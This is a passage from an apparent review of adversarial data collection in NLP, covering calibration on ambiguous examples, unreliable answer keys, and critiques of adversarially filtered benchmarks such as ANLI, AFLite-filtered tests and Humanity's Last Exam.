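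The track would also have tested what proportion of adversarial questions works best in a training set of fixed size, which the three experiments did not. When Bartolo and colleagues and Kaushik and colleagues mixed the two kinds of question, they added adversarial questions to an ordinary set, which made the total larger. A Track 2 team was limited to exactly 10,000 questions, so each adversarial question would have replaced an ordinary one. The best proportion under that limit is still unknown. The *Beat the AI* scores suggest that it depends on how hard the adversarial questions are, since 10,000 questions written against BiDAF worked well without any SQuAD questions, while those written against RoBERTa were most useful when combined with ordinary questions.

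## Ambiguous examples and unreliable answer keys

All of these training experiments scored a model against one reference answer per example. People sometimes disagree about what that answer should be, so a model's answer may differ from the annotator's without being wrong. Two papers at the workshop studied this problem. *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data* (Li and Michael, 2022) tested how adversarial training affects a model's confidence on ambiguous examples. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (Ding, Botzer and Weninger, 2022) tested how often people accept a dataset's official answers.

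### Confidence and calibration

A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the label it chooses. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
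| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by the number of predictions, which here is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. This model is overconfident because its confidence exceeds its accuracy in both rows. A second model could choose the same 100 labels with confidences of 75% and 55% and be perfectly calibrated. So two equally accurate models can differ greatly in how far a user should trust their confidence.

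Disagreement among people makes calibration harder to define. Suppose 100 people label an NLI example: 70 say that the hypothesis follows from the text, and 30 say that it is neutral. A model is 99% confident that it follows. If the majority label counts as correct, the model is right and its confidence is nearly ideal. But if the correct label is that of one person picked at random, the model has a 70% chance of being right, so it is overconfident by 29 points. Li and Michael compared their models with the full distribution of human labels, so a model could be overconfident even when most people chose the same answer.

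### How searching and checking change the mix

Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce −log p(y | x), a penalty that grows as the model gives the annotator's label y a lower probability on example x. It reduces the average penalty over a fixed collection of examples. Li and Michael relate adversarial collection to a more demanding goal, in which an opponent chooses the distribution D that the examples come from:

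min over θ of max over D of E[−log p(y | x, θ)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and E for the average. On an example that everyone labels the same way, a good model's penalty is close to zero. On one that splits people 70 to 30, a model does best by assigning probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and its average penalty is still −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.61. An opponent who looks for high penalties will therefore keep returning to ambiguous examples, even if the model has nothing more to learn from them.

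The same thing can happen when people look for errors. Suppose annotators write 1,000 examples. Everyone agrees on the labels of 900, and the model gets 5% of these wrong. People split 70 to 30 on the labels of the other 100, and the model always chooses the majority label. Annotators who hold the minority view will write about 30 of those 100, and each will look like an error by the model.

ANLI also has a rule that two of up to three checkers must agree with the writer. The chance that an ambiguous example with a minority label passes this check is 0.3² + 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21.6%.

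| | Clear examples | Ambiguous examples | Share ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything written | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Apparent model errors | 45 | 30 | 40% |
| Errors left under ANLI's rule | 45 | 6.5 | 13% |
| Errors left if the first two checkers must both agree | 45 | 2.7 | 6% |

The search quadruples the share of ambiguous examples, and the checking then removes most of them. Li and Michael worried about both effects. In this example, whether too many or too few ambiguous examples remain depends on how strict the check is. Those that remain also have a label that 70% of people would reject, because they passed only when the writer and the checkers happened to share the minority view.

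In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) compared examples that most of their models got wrong with examples that most got right. With models of about a billion parameters, a randomly chosen example that most models got wrong had divided people more than a randomly chosen example that most got right about 67% of the time on SNLI and 61% on MNLI. Anyone collecting model errors will therefore also collect examples that people disagree about. According to the DADC Workshop abstracts, Phang and colleagues reported a similar bias in the workshop's proceedings for AFLite, an algorithm that filters easy examples out of existing datasets.

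Nie and colleagues recorded apparent model errors in 18.54% of ANLI's examples, but checkers confirmed errors in only 9.52%. The unconfirmed share of apparent errors rose from 38% in the first round to 51% in each later round. This rise would be expected if real errors became rarer while ambiguous examples remained equally common. It could also mean that annotators wrote more careless or convoluted sentences when the model became harder to beat.

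However, the examples that the model got right went into ANLI's training set unchecked, and by a rough calculation from the published totals they make up more than 90% of it. This can distort the labels as well as the mix of examples. In the invented example, the model and the writer both choose the majority label on 70 ambiguous examples, while only 6.5 examples with the minority label pass checking. The majority label would then appear on about 92% of the ambiguous examples in the training set, even though people split 70 to 30 on them, and a model trained on them would learn to be about 92% confident. Its accuracy would not suffer, because it would still choose the majority label.

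### The effect of training on adversarial data alone

Li and Michael found a similar combination in real models. They trained one model on ordinary NLI data, one on ANLI alone and one on both. The ordinary data came from SNLI, MNLI and FEVER-NLI, a dataset that pairs factual claims with evidence. Their paper omits FEVER-NLI, but they corrected this on the page where they published their code.

They measured ambiguity with ChaosNLI, for which 100 people labelled each example. It includes 3,113 examples from SNLI and MNLI. A hundred labels can distinguish a 70–30 split from a 55–45 split, which the usual five labels cannot do reliably.

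The model trained on ordinary data and the one trained on ANLI did not clearly differ in accuracy. But the ANLI model was considerably more overconfident and worse calibrated, especially on ambiguous examples. Training on both kinds of data reduced the problem. Researchers who use ANLI normally add ordinary data, so Li and Michael did not think their result was a reason to abandon standard practice. The result does give researchers a reason to keep using ordinary data even when a large adversarial set is available.

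The experiment doesn't establish that adversarial writing caused the overconfidence, because the training sets differed in other ways. SNLI and MNLI together have more than 900,000 training examples, while ANLI has 162,865. ChaosNLI's examples also come from SNLI and MNLI, so only the ordinary model was tested on the kinds of text it was trained on. Models often become less well calibrated on unfamiliar text. The models' similar accuracy suggests that the change of text did little harm, but calibration can worsen before accuracy drops. Both differences would also explain why mixing the training sets helped, since the mixed set is larger and includes the familiar text.

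The data from the 20-round study by Wallace and colleagues would allow a cleaner comparison, because its three conditions used the same passages and checking rule. If models trained on equal amounts of data from each condition differed in calibration, the difference would not be due to the subject matter, the amount of data or the checking rule.

Li and Michael showed that adversarial training can make models overconfident, but they tested only one task and one family of models, so they could not show how large the risk is elsewhere. Their result is particularly hard to apply to the competition's task because an NLI model chooses among three labels, whereas an extractive model chooses among hundreds or thousands of overlapping spans. An extractive model might give "New York" and "New York City" 45% each, which would look like uncertainty even though both spans express the same answer. Researchers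 would have to group equivalent spans before they could compare its confidence with an NLI model's.

### Calibration when annotators disagree

Later work makes the ordinary model look like a less satisfactory standard. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa-Large and DeBERTa-v3 on MNLI, which is not adversarial, and tested them on ChaosNLI. Measured against randomly drawn human labels, the expected calibration error was 27.8 points for RoBERTa and 36.0 for DeBERTa. Mixing in ordinary data may therefore bring an adversarially trained model back only to the high level of overconfidence found in ordinary models.

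The usual remedy is temperature scaling. A model computes a score for each label before it converts the scores into probabilities, and temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together without changing which label comes first. Researchers choose the temperature using a separate set of labelled examples. Tao and colleagues compared several kinds of label for this step:

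| How the temperature was chosen | RoBERTa-Large error | DeBERTa-v3 error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.8 | 36.0 |
| Majority labels | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| All the annotators' labels | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| One randomly drawn label per example | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Fitting the temperature to majority labels removes much of the overconfidence but leaves more than ten points of it. This is because, as in the 70–30 example, if the reference always gives the majority label, the penalty keeps falling as the model's confidence in that label rises towards 100%, although 30% of people would give a different answer. Using a small artificial dataset, Tao and colleagues showed that the correction can also do harm that a check against majority labels would miss. It reduced the error measured against majority labels from 3.3 to 1.1 points, but raised the error against individual people's labels from 6.3 to 9.6.

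The good result from a single label per example is useful because collecting hundreds is expensive. One random label is weak evidence about any particular example, but over thousands of examples the minority labels appear about as often as annotators choose them. A collection project would only have to keep one person's answer to each example along with the result of the vote.

A model can be well calibrated on average without distinguishing ambiguous examples from clear ones. If people agree with the majority label 70% of the time overall, a model that always gives that label 70% confidence has no calibration error, even though some examples are obvious and others divide people evenly. Tao and colleagues obtained calibration errors of 4.2 and 2.7 points with majority labels alone by assuming the same amount of doubt about every example. So most of the gain on this measure comes from making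 the model less confident on every example.

Mickus and colleagues tested whether models are less certain about the particular examples that divide people, and they found only a weak connection. They used the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when a model spreads them evenly over the labels, and averaged it over groups of models. These are its rank correlations with the corresponding measure of human disagreement:

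| Dataset and training labels | Smaller BERT models | Models of about a billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI, SNLI part, single labels | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| ChaosNLI, MNLI part, single labels | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| DynaSent, single labels | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| DynaSent, the spread of human labels | 0.14 | 0.20 |

DynaSent is a sentiment dataset built through rounds of adversarial collection. Training on the spread of each example's labels (soft labels) helped the larger models a little and the smaller ones hardly at all. These results may understate the benefit of soft labels, because DynaSent has only five labels per example, too few to measure disagreement well. The models were also small by 2025 standards, and the researchers had not tuned them for each task. Still, the results give little reason to think that a model's uncertainty could replace several human opinions.

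Mickus and colleagues also cite Baan and colleagues, who argue that the usual calibration error makes no sense when people disagree, because it assumes one correct label. Baan and colleagues would instead compare the model's probabilities with the spread of human labels on each example. Tao and colleagues kept a calibration error as a practical measure of what a user would experience, but also compared the probabilities directly with the spread of labels. The direct comparison is the better test of Li and Michael's concern that adversarial training would create a blind spot for ambiguous examples in particular.

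### Verifying labels after the fact

Ding and colleagues studied disagreement about the answer key. Their task was entity linking, in which a system finds the names of real people, places and things in a text and matches each one to the right entry in a reference work such as Wikipedia. In "Washington beat Dallas", for example, the system has to link "Washington" to a sports team, not to the city, the state or the president.

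Researchers usually have people label the texts in an entity-linking dataset beforehand, then count a model's answer as correct only if it matches those labels. The match normally has to be exact. If the official label covers "the Washington team" and the model links only "Washington", the model can lose the point even if both links lead to a suitable page. It also loses a point for each genuine name it links that the annotators overlooked.

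Ding and colleagues instead asked people to judge existing labels. They took eight well-known datasets and two systems, E2E and REL, and treated the official labels as if they came from a third system. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a text with the linked words highlighted. They could open the Wikipedia page for each link and then accept it, replace it with a better page or remove it, but they could not add missing labels. The researchers assigned texts and systems to workers at random, so only chance could give one system more generous judges.

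Workers usually accepted around 90% or more of the labels from each of the three sources. They accepted E2E's labels more often than the official ones on every dataset, though the difference was slight on some. The models scored much lower when Ding and colleagues compared the same predictions with the official labels in the usual way.

Some of that gap comes from omissions in the official labels. In a longer version of the paper with the same title, Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021) reported that the official labels lacked between 10% and 70% of the links that workers had accepted from at least one source, depending on the dataset. Workers accepted 96.4% of ACE2004's official labels, the highest rate for any dataset, but those labels lacked nearly 65% of the accepted links. ACE2004 has only 257 official labels, while E2E produced 1,355 for the same texts. If every extra label counts as an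 error, E2E's precision on ACE2004 cannot exceed 257 out of 1,355, or 19%.

### Whether the verifiers were too lenient

Accepting a label is easier than producing one, and people tend to accept what they are offered. The longer version of the paper discusses this tendency, called the default effect, and describes rejecting a label as the more deliberate choice. The task probably strengthened the effect, since a worker who thought a link was wrong had to search for a better one.

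The pay also suggests that workers judged quickly. They received $3 for a batch of 20 tasks, which Ding and colleagues estimated at about $9 an hour, or a minute per task. Based on the published totals, each task had about five labels on average, which leaves around 11 seconds per label to read the context, open the Wikipedia page and decide.

Each batch contained one control task with three labels, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who failed it. This would have excluded people who clicked at random, but perhaps not those who accepted anything plausible. A better test would mix many deliberately wrong links into the texts and report how often workers accepted them, but Ding and colleagues give no such rate.

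They report high agreement. Three workers judged each link that both systems and the official labels had produced, and two or more of them rejected the link in fewer than 5% of cases. But a link that both systems and the original annotators chose is likely to be easy, and three lenient workers would agree as often as three careful ones.

Leniency therefore makes the acceptance rates poor estimates of accuracy. It affects the comparison between systems less, because the same kind of worker judged all of them. If workers accept every correct label and half of the wrong ones, labels that are 90% and 80% correct will have acceptance rates of 95% and 90%, so the gap narrows but the order stays the same.

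The order can change if one source's mistakes look more convincing. Suppose that 95% of the official labels are correct, and that workers accept all of the correct labels and 20% of the wrong ones, for an acceptance rate of 96%. A model whose labels are 92% correct would reach 96.8% if workers accepted 60% of its mistakes. This could plausibly happen, because a model that links a name to the best-known page with that title will often make mistakes that a hurried reader doesn't notice.

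Ding and colleagues concluded that models sometimes do better than the people who wrote the official labels, at least in the judgment of other annotators. They described the two groups of annotators as basically the same, but two students had labelled the AIDA texts, which make up three of the eight datasets, and the lead researcher had settled their disagreements. A crowdworker's 11-second judgment is weak grounds for overruling their labels. The study gives stronger evidence that exact matching marks many acceptable answers as wrong. The missing labels in ACE2004 would also be a problem even if the workers had been stricter.

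### What to ask a validator

Track 1 required each question to have one valid answer, so a model that gave a defensible answer should not have counted as fooled. But the expert had to notice that the answer was defensible, and a lenient expert could raise or lower the score, depending on how the check was set up.

Suppose the model's answer differs from a team's on 60 of 100 questions. On 45 of them only the team's answer is acceptable, and on the other 15 both are. An expert who checks whether the team's answer is right will approve all 60, while one who checks whether the model's answer is wrong will approve 45. If rejected questions stay in the total, the score is 60% or 45%, even with the same questions, the same model and experts who know the passages equally well. This 15-point difference is about twice the gap between Longhorns' and Fireworks' own counts.

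In a fairer procedure, the expert would see both answers in random order, without being told which was the team's, and could judge both acceptable. The expert could also answer the question before seeing either of them. This is closer to the informal test that Bartolo gave Kovatchev, and it avoids the default effect. It takes longer, but the extra time would be small for a hundred questions per team.

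A single expert's verdict also doesn't show how often another expert would disagree. More judges help only if the question has a stable answer. *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* had new raters repeat the labelling of nine highly cited evaluation datasets. It found that in three of them the majority votes had zero reliability, because the individual raters disagreed too much for voting to help. Track 1's questions were probably less subjective than those three datasets, since each answer had to be in the passage. But teams were looking for unusual questions, and two or three independent verdicts on each would have shown how much of a team's lead depended on disputed questions.

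The strict rule of one valid answer is right for a contest, where a team should not gain from a question that nobody can settle. It is less suitable for training data, because discarding every disputed question leaves no examples on which the model should be unsure. A project could instead exclude disputed questions from the score but keep them for training, along with each checker's answer. It has already paid for those answers, and the ChaosNLI results suggest that even one per example, chosen at random, would be enough to correct a model's overall confidence.

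## Whether adversarial test sets can rank models fairly

A test can rank models unfairly if all its questions come from one model's mistakes, even if its answer key is perfect. In an invited talk at the workshop, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman (2022) called adversarial collection "unfixably broken" as a way of making benchmark test sets.

Bowman still thought the method promising for collecting training data, analysing how a model behaves and comparing the robustness of a known set of models. The 2021 trial of SynQA was a comparison of this sort, because every model faced questions aimed at its own weaknesses. By contrast, researchers collect a benchmark's questions once, often against a single model, and other people then use them for years to score models built later.

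### What a test leaves out

According to Bowman, a benchmark is meant to measure how well a model performs a particular language task, in a particular variety of language and on particular topics. Its examples have to cover the normal variation in the language and test every skill the task requires, without giveaways that let a bad model score well. Many ordinary test sets fall short, and models reach high scores on them too easily. Adversarial collection guarantees that the best current model will score badly, so the test no longer looks too easy, but this doesn't necessarily make it more representative.

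The contents of an adversarial test set depend more on the weaknesses of the model used to collect it than on the researchers' idea of the task. If that model answers questions about dates almost perfectly, annotators trying to beat it will stop asking about dates, and a new model that is poor at dates will lose little on the finished test. Something like this happened in the randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues, where questions beginning with "when" were much rarer among those that had fooled BERT than among ordinary ones. This problem is compatible with Kovatchev and colleagues' defence of Longhorns' unusual questions as a fair target for improving systems, since a question can expose a real weakness without belonging in a benchmark.

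Bowman also argued that scores on these tests don't measure ability. Any system that makes some errors, or some debatable judgments, will score zero on a test made only of those cases. People make errors too, so researchers could build a reading test on which a given person scores zero, and nobody would conclude that this person can't read. Debatable cases make such a test easier to build. When a question has two defensible answers, an annotator who has just seen the model choose one can easily settle on the other without noticing the bias.

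Readers who take such scores at face value will think models are worse than they are. Bowman called this underclaiming and thought it dangerous. Companies that run language models may stop listening to researchers whose assessments they know are wrong. Governments and researchers also need to prepare for very capable systems long before they arrive, and are unlikely to if they keep hearing that the current ones don't work.

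### Two equally accurate models

Bowman's other main objection in the talk was to what he called ranking artefacts, predictable patterns in a benchmark's rankings that do not come from differences in ability. The adversary model scores zero by construction, and models similar to it score low.

Suppose four models answer the same 1,000 ordinary questions. Model A gets 100 wrong, and researchers make a test out of those 100.

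| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 questions | Errors shared with A | Score on A's 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100 | 0% |
| B, an unrelated model | 90% | 40 | 60% |
| C, an improved version of A | 91% | 80 | 20% |
| D, a weaker unrelated model | 80% | 60 | 40% |

A and B are equally accurate, but the test puts B 60 points ahead. A test made of B's errors would put A 60 points ahead. C is the most accurate of the four and still finishes behind D, which makes more than twice as many errors. A model's score on this test is

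1 − (errors it shares with A) / (errors A makes)

and its other errors don't enter the formula. D gets 140 questions wrong that A gets right, and none of them count against it.

Bowman's definition of adversarial collection covers only datasets made entirely of one system's failures. A mixed test, such as Track 1's set of successful and failed attempts, is less distorted. If the researchers added 100 randomly chosen questions that A gets right, the expected scores would be 50% for A, 77% for B, 59% for C and 62% for D. The gap between A and B would shrink from 60 points to 27, but C would still score below D. A and B tie only when A's errors make up 10% of the test, as they do among the original questions. Keeping the failed attempts therefore helps, but a set like Track 1's, where the opponent model got around half the questions wrong, would still be a poor way to compare models related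 to the opponent with other models.

### Filtering tests with eighteen models

The size of the effect depends on how much real models' errors overlap. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, a preprint that Bowman co-wrote, using 18 pretrained language models with about 18 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They used four existing datasets: SNLI and MNLI for natural language inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA for multiple-choice questions about common sense.

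Paying people to write questions against 18 models would have been very expensive. Most of the experiments instead used AFLite, an algorithm that removes the easy examples from a dataset that already exists. It works as follows:

1. Train the adversary model briefly on the task, using 10% of the training examples for SNLI and MNLI and 5,000 examples for the other two datasets. Then use it to convert every example into a list of numbers.
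2. Train 64 simple classifiers on these numbers, each with a different random selection of the training examples (50,000 of them for MNLI).
3. For each test example, work out the share of the classifiers that predict the right label.
4. Remove every test example that at least 75% of them, or 48 of the 64, get right. Remove the most predictable training examples too, up to 10,000 per round for SNLI and MNLI and 500 for the others.
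5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining examples, and stop when a round finds too few predictable training examples to fill its quota. The surviving test examples form the hard test.

Earlier researchers had used AFLite before splitting a dataset into training and test examples. Phang and colleagues changed it so that no classifier trained on a test example. With most adversary models, the first round removed more than half of the test examples. The team then trained all 18 models separately, in the normal way, and scored each on every filtered test set.

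Stronger adversary models produced harder tests. On the full MNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. When the test was filtered with the strongest adversary, the large version of DeBERTa v3, no model scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, and most models stayed well above chance. Phang and colleagues suspected that these datasets were harder to begin with, so the simple classifiers found fewer easy examples to remove.

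The weakest models were a mild exception. On three of the four datasets, they did slightly better when a stronger model had done the filtering. This may be because weak models rely on the same simple shortcuts, so filtering with one weak model leaves examples that other weak models also get wrong.

### Unstable rankings and disputed labels

The models' ranking depended on which model was used as the adversary to filter the test set. On SNLI and MNLI, strong adversaries greatly distorted the ranking. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, better models still tended to rank higher, though their exact order varied.

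Phang and colleagues considered that filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the models may simply be guessing on most of the hard examples that remain, which would make their order partly random. Noise could explain much of the ordering. With strong adversaries, the 18 MNLI scores fell within a range of about ten points, an average of 0.6 points between neighbours. If 1,000 examples had survived the filter, chance would give each score a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, enough to reorder many of them.

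But when each model was tested on a set that a copy of itself had filtered, all but the weakest fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. Noise doesn't explain this, because it would move a model in the middle of the table up about as often as down. The copy had been trained on the task separately and more briefly, so the two versions mainly had their pretraining in common. The handicap therefore probably extends to other models built on the same base, as it does for Model C in the invented example.

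Filtering also favoured examples that people disagree about. SNLI and MNLI have five human labels for each test example, and the majority label counts as correct. The table gives the share of individual labels that matched the majority.

| Model used for filtering | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None (the full test) | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Smallest MiniBERTa | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| BERT-Large | 79.8% | 77.8% |
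| RoBERTa-Large | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| DeBERTa v3, large | 73.2% | 73.2% |

An agreement of 88.5% means an average of about 4.4 people in five chose the majority label, and 73.2% means about 3.7. The minimum is 60%, because the datasets include only examples on which at least three of the five agreed. Agreement was about 90% on the examples AFLite removed in its first round, whichever model did the filtering. A comparison of models on the filtered tests therefore depends heavily on the labels that people dispute most.

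Disputed labels can't account for all the difficulty. On the hardest version of MNLI, annotators matched the majority label 73% of the time, while no model matched it more than 45% of the time. The annotators' figure is somewhat inflated because each person's vote helped decide the majority, but the gap is large. Phang and colleagues could not tell how many of the surviving examples were really difficult, how many were ambiguous and how many were mislabelled. They suggested collecting more labels for the disputed examples and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of human answers.

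### Thinner evidence on human-written tests

AFLite only selects from existing examples, whereas the workshop was about people writing new ones. The only human-written adversarial datasets Phang and colleagues used were ANLI and AdversarialQA, on which they tested models trained on ordinary data. On ANLI's first round, about half the models did no better than chance. On the other two rounds, which annotators wrote against RoBERTa-Large, only the largest DeBERTa models clearly beat chance. RoBERTa-Large scored well below the one-third accuracy expected from random guessing, which suggests that the examples were selected for its errors. On AdversarialQA, nearly every model had an F1 above 20, and questions written against stronger models were harder for all the models tested.

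On both datasets, better models still tended to score higher, and the tests seemed only slightly harder for the adversary models than for others. But only two of the models tested, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, had served as adversaries for these datasets. Neither was among the strongest of the 18 models, whose rankings filtering had distorted most. Phang and colleagues therefore drew no strong conclusions about human-written tests.

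The workshop's proceedings contain only a one-page abstract with the same title. In it, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) added a third method, TextFooler, which replaces words in an existing example with near-synonyms until the model changes its answer. They reported that all three methods made tests harder, especially with strong adversaries, and that rankings could be unstable, but they gave no separate figures for TextFooler. They mentioned 18 adversary models across the three methods. ANLI and AdversarialQA had used only BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, so most of the evidence on the choice of adversary must come from automatic methods.

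The abstract is also less favorable to the approach than the preprint, which had concluded that adversarial construction "can be a viable approach" if researchers test a wide range of models and do not judge a dataset's difficulty by the adversary's score. The abstract describes it as a way of avoiding the more serious challenge of building precise benchmarks by conventional means, and advises researchers to "tread carefully". Neither version goes as far as calling the approach "unfixably broken". Bowman's logical point is sound for a test made only of one model's failures, but the experiments do not show how badly human-written tests distort comparisons among models that are not closely related to the adversary.

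### New questions, more adversaries and adjusted scores

The method's advocates can answer that a dynamic test is meant to be temporary. Researchers replace the adversary model and collect new questions, so no model is at a disadvantage for long.

This is fair to the models that take a turn as adversary. In the invented example, suppose one round consists of A's errors and the next of B's. A scores 0% and then 60%, B scores 60% and then 0%, and both average 30%. But suppose another model, E, is equally accurate and has not been an adversary. If it shares 40 errors with A and 40 with B, it averages 60%, twice their score. Each round also has different questions, so a model may score higher in a later round only because the questions were easier.

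Using several adversary models can reduce the problem, depending on how researchers combine them. Suppose that A and B also make 20 of E's errors.

| The test consists of | Questions | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that A got wrong | 100 | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Questions that A or B got wrong | 160 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Questions that both A and B got wrong | 40 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

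The newcomer's lead over the adversaries falls to 25 points if one adversary's failure is enough to admit a question. The lead is 50 points if every adversary has to fail, because they all score zero. Phang and colleagues thought that using a diverse group of adversaries might make AFLite fairer to models, but would take much more computing and still select too many disputed examples.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a rule between these two. Contributors submit difficult questions with answers such as numbers or polynomials, and the platform accepts a question only if at most three of five current models solve it. The five models' average score on accepted questions therefore cannot exceed 60% unless their answers change on a second attempt, but a model outside the group has no such limit. The guidelines also exclude questions that models get wrong only because of a trivial misunderstanding,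 such as reading a variable called π as the number. Contributors therefore have to consider why the models failed, which addresses some of Bowman's worry about what a test covers.

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, proposed reporting accuracy separately for each level of difficulty. Overall accuracy is a weighted average:

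accuracy = Σ p(h) × R(h)

Here p(h) is the share of examples with difficulty h, and R(h) is the model's accuracy on them. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy examples right and 50% of hard ones. It scores 86% on an ordinary test with 80% easy examples and 59% on an adversarial test with 20% easy examples. Anyone who knows the two accuracies from the adversarial test and the ordinary mix can calculate the ordinary score of 86%.

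Reweighting the results worked well in the researchers' experiments with image classifiers. One network scored 69.1% on a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, to which they had added hard images. Reweighting gave an estimate of 76.4% for the ordinary test, close to the network's actual score of 76.7%.

The correction requires the examples at each level of difficulty to be a fair sample of ordinary examples at that level. When Mehrbakhsh and colleagues changed the mix of garments among the hard images in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the estimate for a simple network was 78.8%, while its true score was 75.0%. Human adversaries depart much further from the ordinary mix. Longhorns' question about an imaginary belt of dust, for example, was unlike anything people usually ask. The correction also fails for the adversary model, A, because it scores zero on its own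 errors at every level of difficulty, and reweighting those scores cannot give 90%.

The definition of difficulty matters too. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues measured it by the average error of many models, and warned that these models should predate the adversarial changes to the benchmark. AdvScore, a later metric, also takes human answers into account.

Bowman preferred to build hard tests slowly. Researchers would choose the phenomena and subjects worth studying, hire careful workers to collect a representative sample and check every example thoroughly. Such tests could be small, because pretrained models no longer need a large training set from the benchmark. Adversarial collection could still help researchers decide which phenomena to include. Small tests are less precise, however. With 500 questions, a model that gets 90% right has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the test could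 not reliably separate models a point apart.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The dispute also applies to prominent tests of much newer models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented 2,500 difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, offered $500,000 in prizes. Several leading models attempted each question before submission. A question went forward only if the models could not solve it or, for multiple-choice questions, if they did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts, and experts then reviewed them in two rounds.

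This resembles the strict rule in the invented example, in which every adversary has to fail. Scores at launch were accordingly low, with GPT-4o at 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4.1% and o1 at 8.0%. Phan and colleagues wrote that the low scores were "partially by design" and warned against treating small changes near zero as progress. They attributed the few correct answers to randomness in models' responses, since a model that fails once may succeed on another attempt. They chose not to remove those questions with stricter filtering.

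These warnings address Bowman's point about absolute scores. The paper's main text does not discuss whether the screening lowers the rank of the models used for it. The launch results are consistent with such an effect. The two highest scores were 13.4% for o3-mini and 8.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models came out in January 2025, the same month as the exam, so they were probably too new to have been used to screen its questions. But they may also have been better models, and they took only the questions without images, so the table cannot show how much of their lead came from the screening.

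The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains to a general audience that the organisers rejected questions that models could answer and that "the low scores were the point". Its headline still encourages the kind of conclusion Bowman called underclaiming. By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 had scored 48.4% on the exam, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

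The handicap from screening should fade as the models used for screening become obsolete. A model from 2026 may share few errors with those of 2024, so the exam is closer to an ordinary hard test when comparing newer models. It has also become less useful for measuring the best models. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, lists the full exam among its legacy evaluations on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and includes a version called HLE-Diamond in its current index.

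Errors in the answer key don't diminish in the same way, and screening makes them more common, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail when the key is wrong. If 3% of 70,000 submitted questions had wrong answers in the key and the models "failed" on all of them, they would account for 2,100 questions, or 16% of the 13,000 that went to the reviewers. The real proportion is uncertain, because some of the 70,000 attempts may have been revisions of the same question, and the reviewers should have caught some of the errors.

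*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions, in which 16 had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. That is an error rate of about 16%, with a margin of error of about seven points. In a July 2025 analysis that Phan and colleagues cite, Skarlinski and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. On the 99 physics questions, a physicist who answered every question correctly would score about 84%, and a model could gain on a better one by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answers.

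### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used a much weaker adversarial filter. The test, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, measures whether models get easy questions right every time. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions are in groups of four close variants, each group built from one original question.

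Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 tried each original question four times. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model made an error. The question also had to test a single skill, be easy to explain and relate to, and make a model's failure look absurd.

A question needs only one error in 20 attempts to pass the filter. If all five models had a 95% chance of answering it correctly on each attempt, the question would pass 64% of the time. At 99%, it would still pass 18% of the time. No model has to score zero, and a model in the group may have answered many of the original questions correctly on every attempt, so the ranking is much less distorted than it would be under the Last Exam's rule.

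Some bias is still possible. If Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, made most of the errors that got questions into the exam, the exam would focus too much on its weaknesses, which other Gemini models might share. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that a rival's model came top with 92.4%. The exam may have handicapped Google's models, or they may be less consistent, and the result fits both equally well. Comparing the rankings on the questions that each of the five models had failed would help to separate the two explanations. Kelly and colleagues describe the filter as a way to exclude tasks that models had already mastered, and they do not mention an effect on rankings in their account of how they chose the questions.

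Bowman's warning about absolute scores applies here too. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variants. The filter removed questions on which none of the five screening models had erred, so the models are probably more reliable on easy questions in general than these figures indicate. For the five screening models, the filter also tends to widen the gap between the two measures, because it keeps questions that a model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others.

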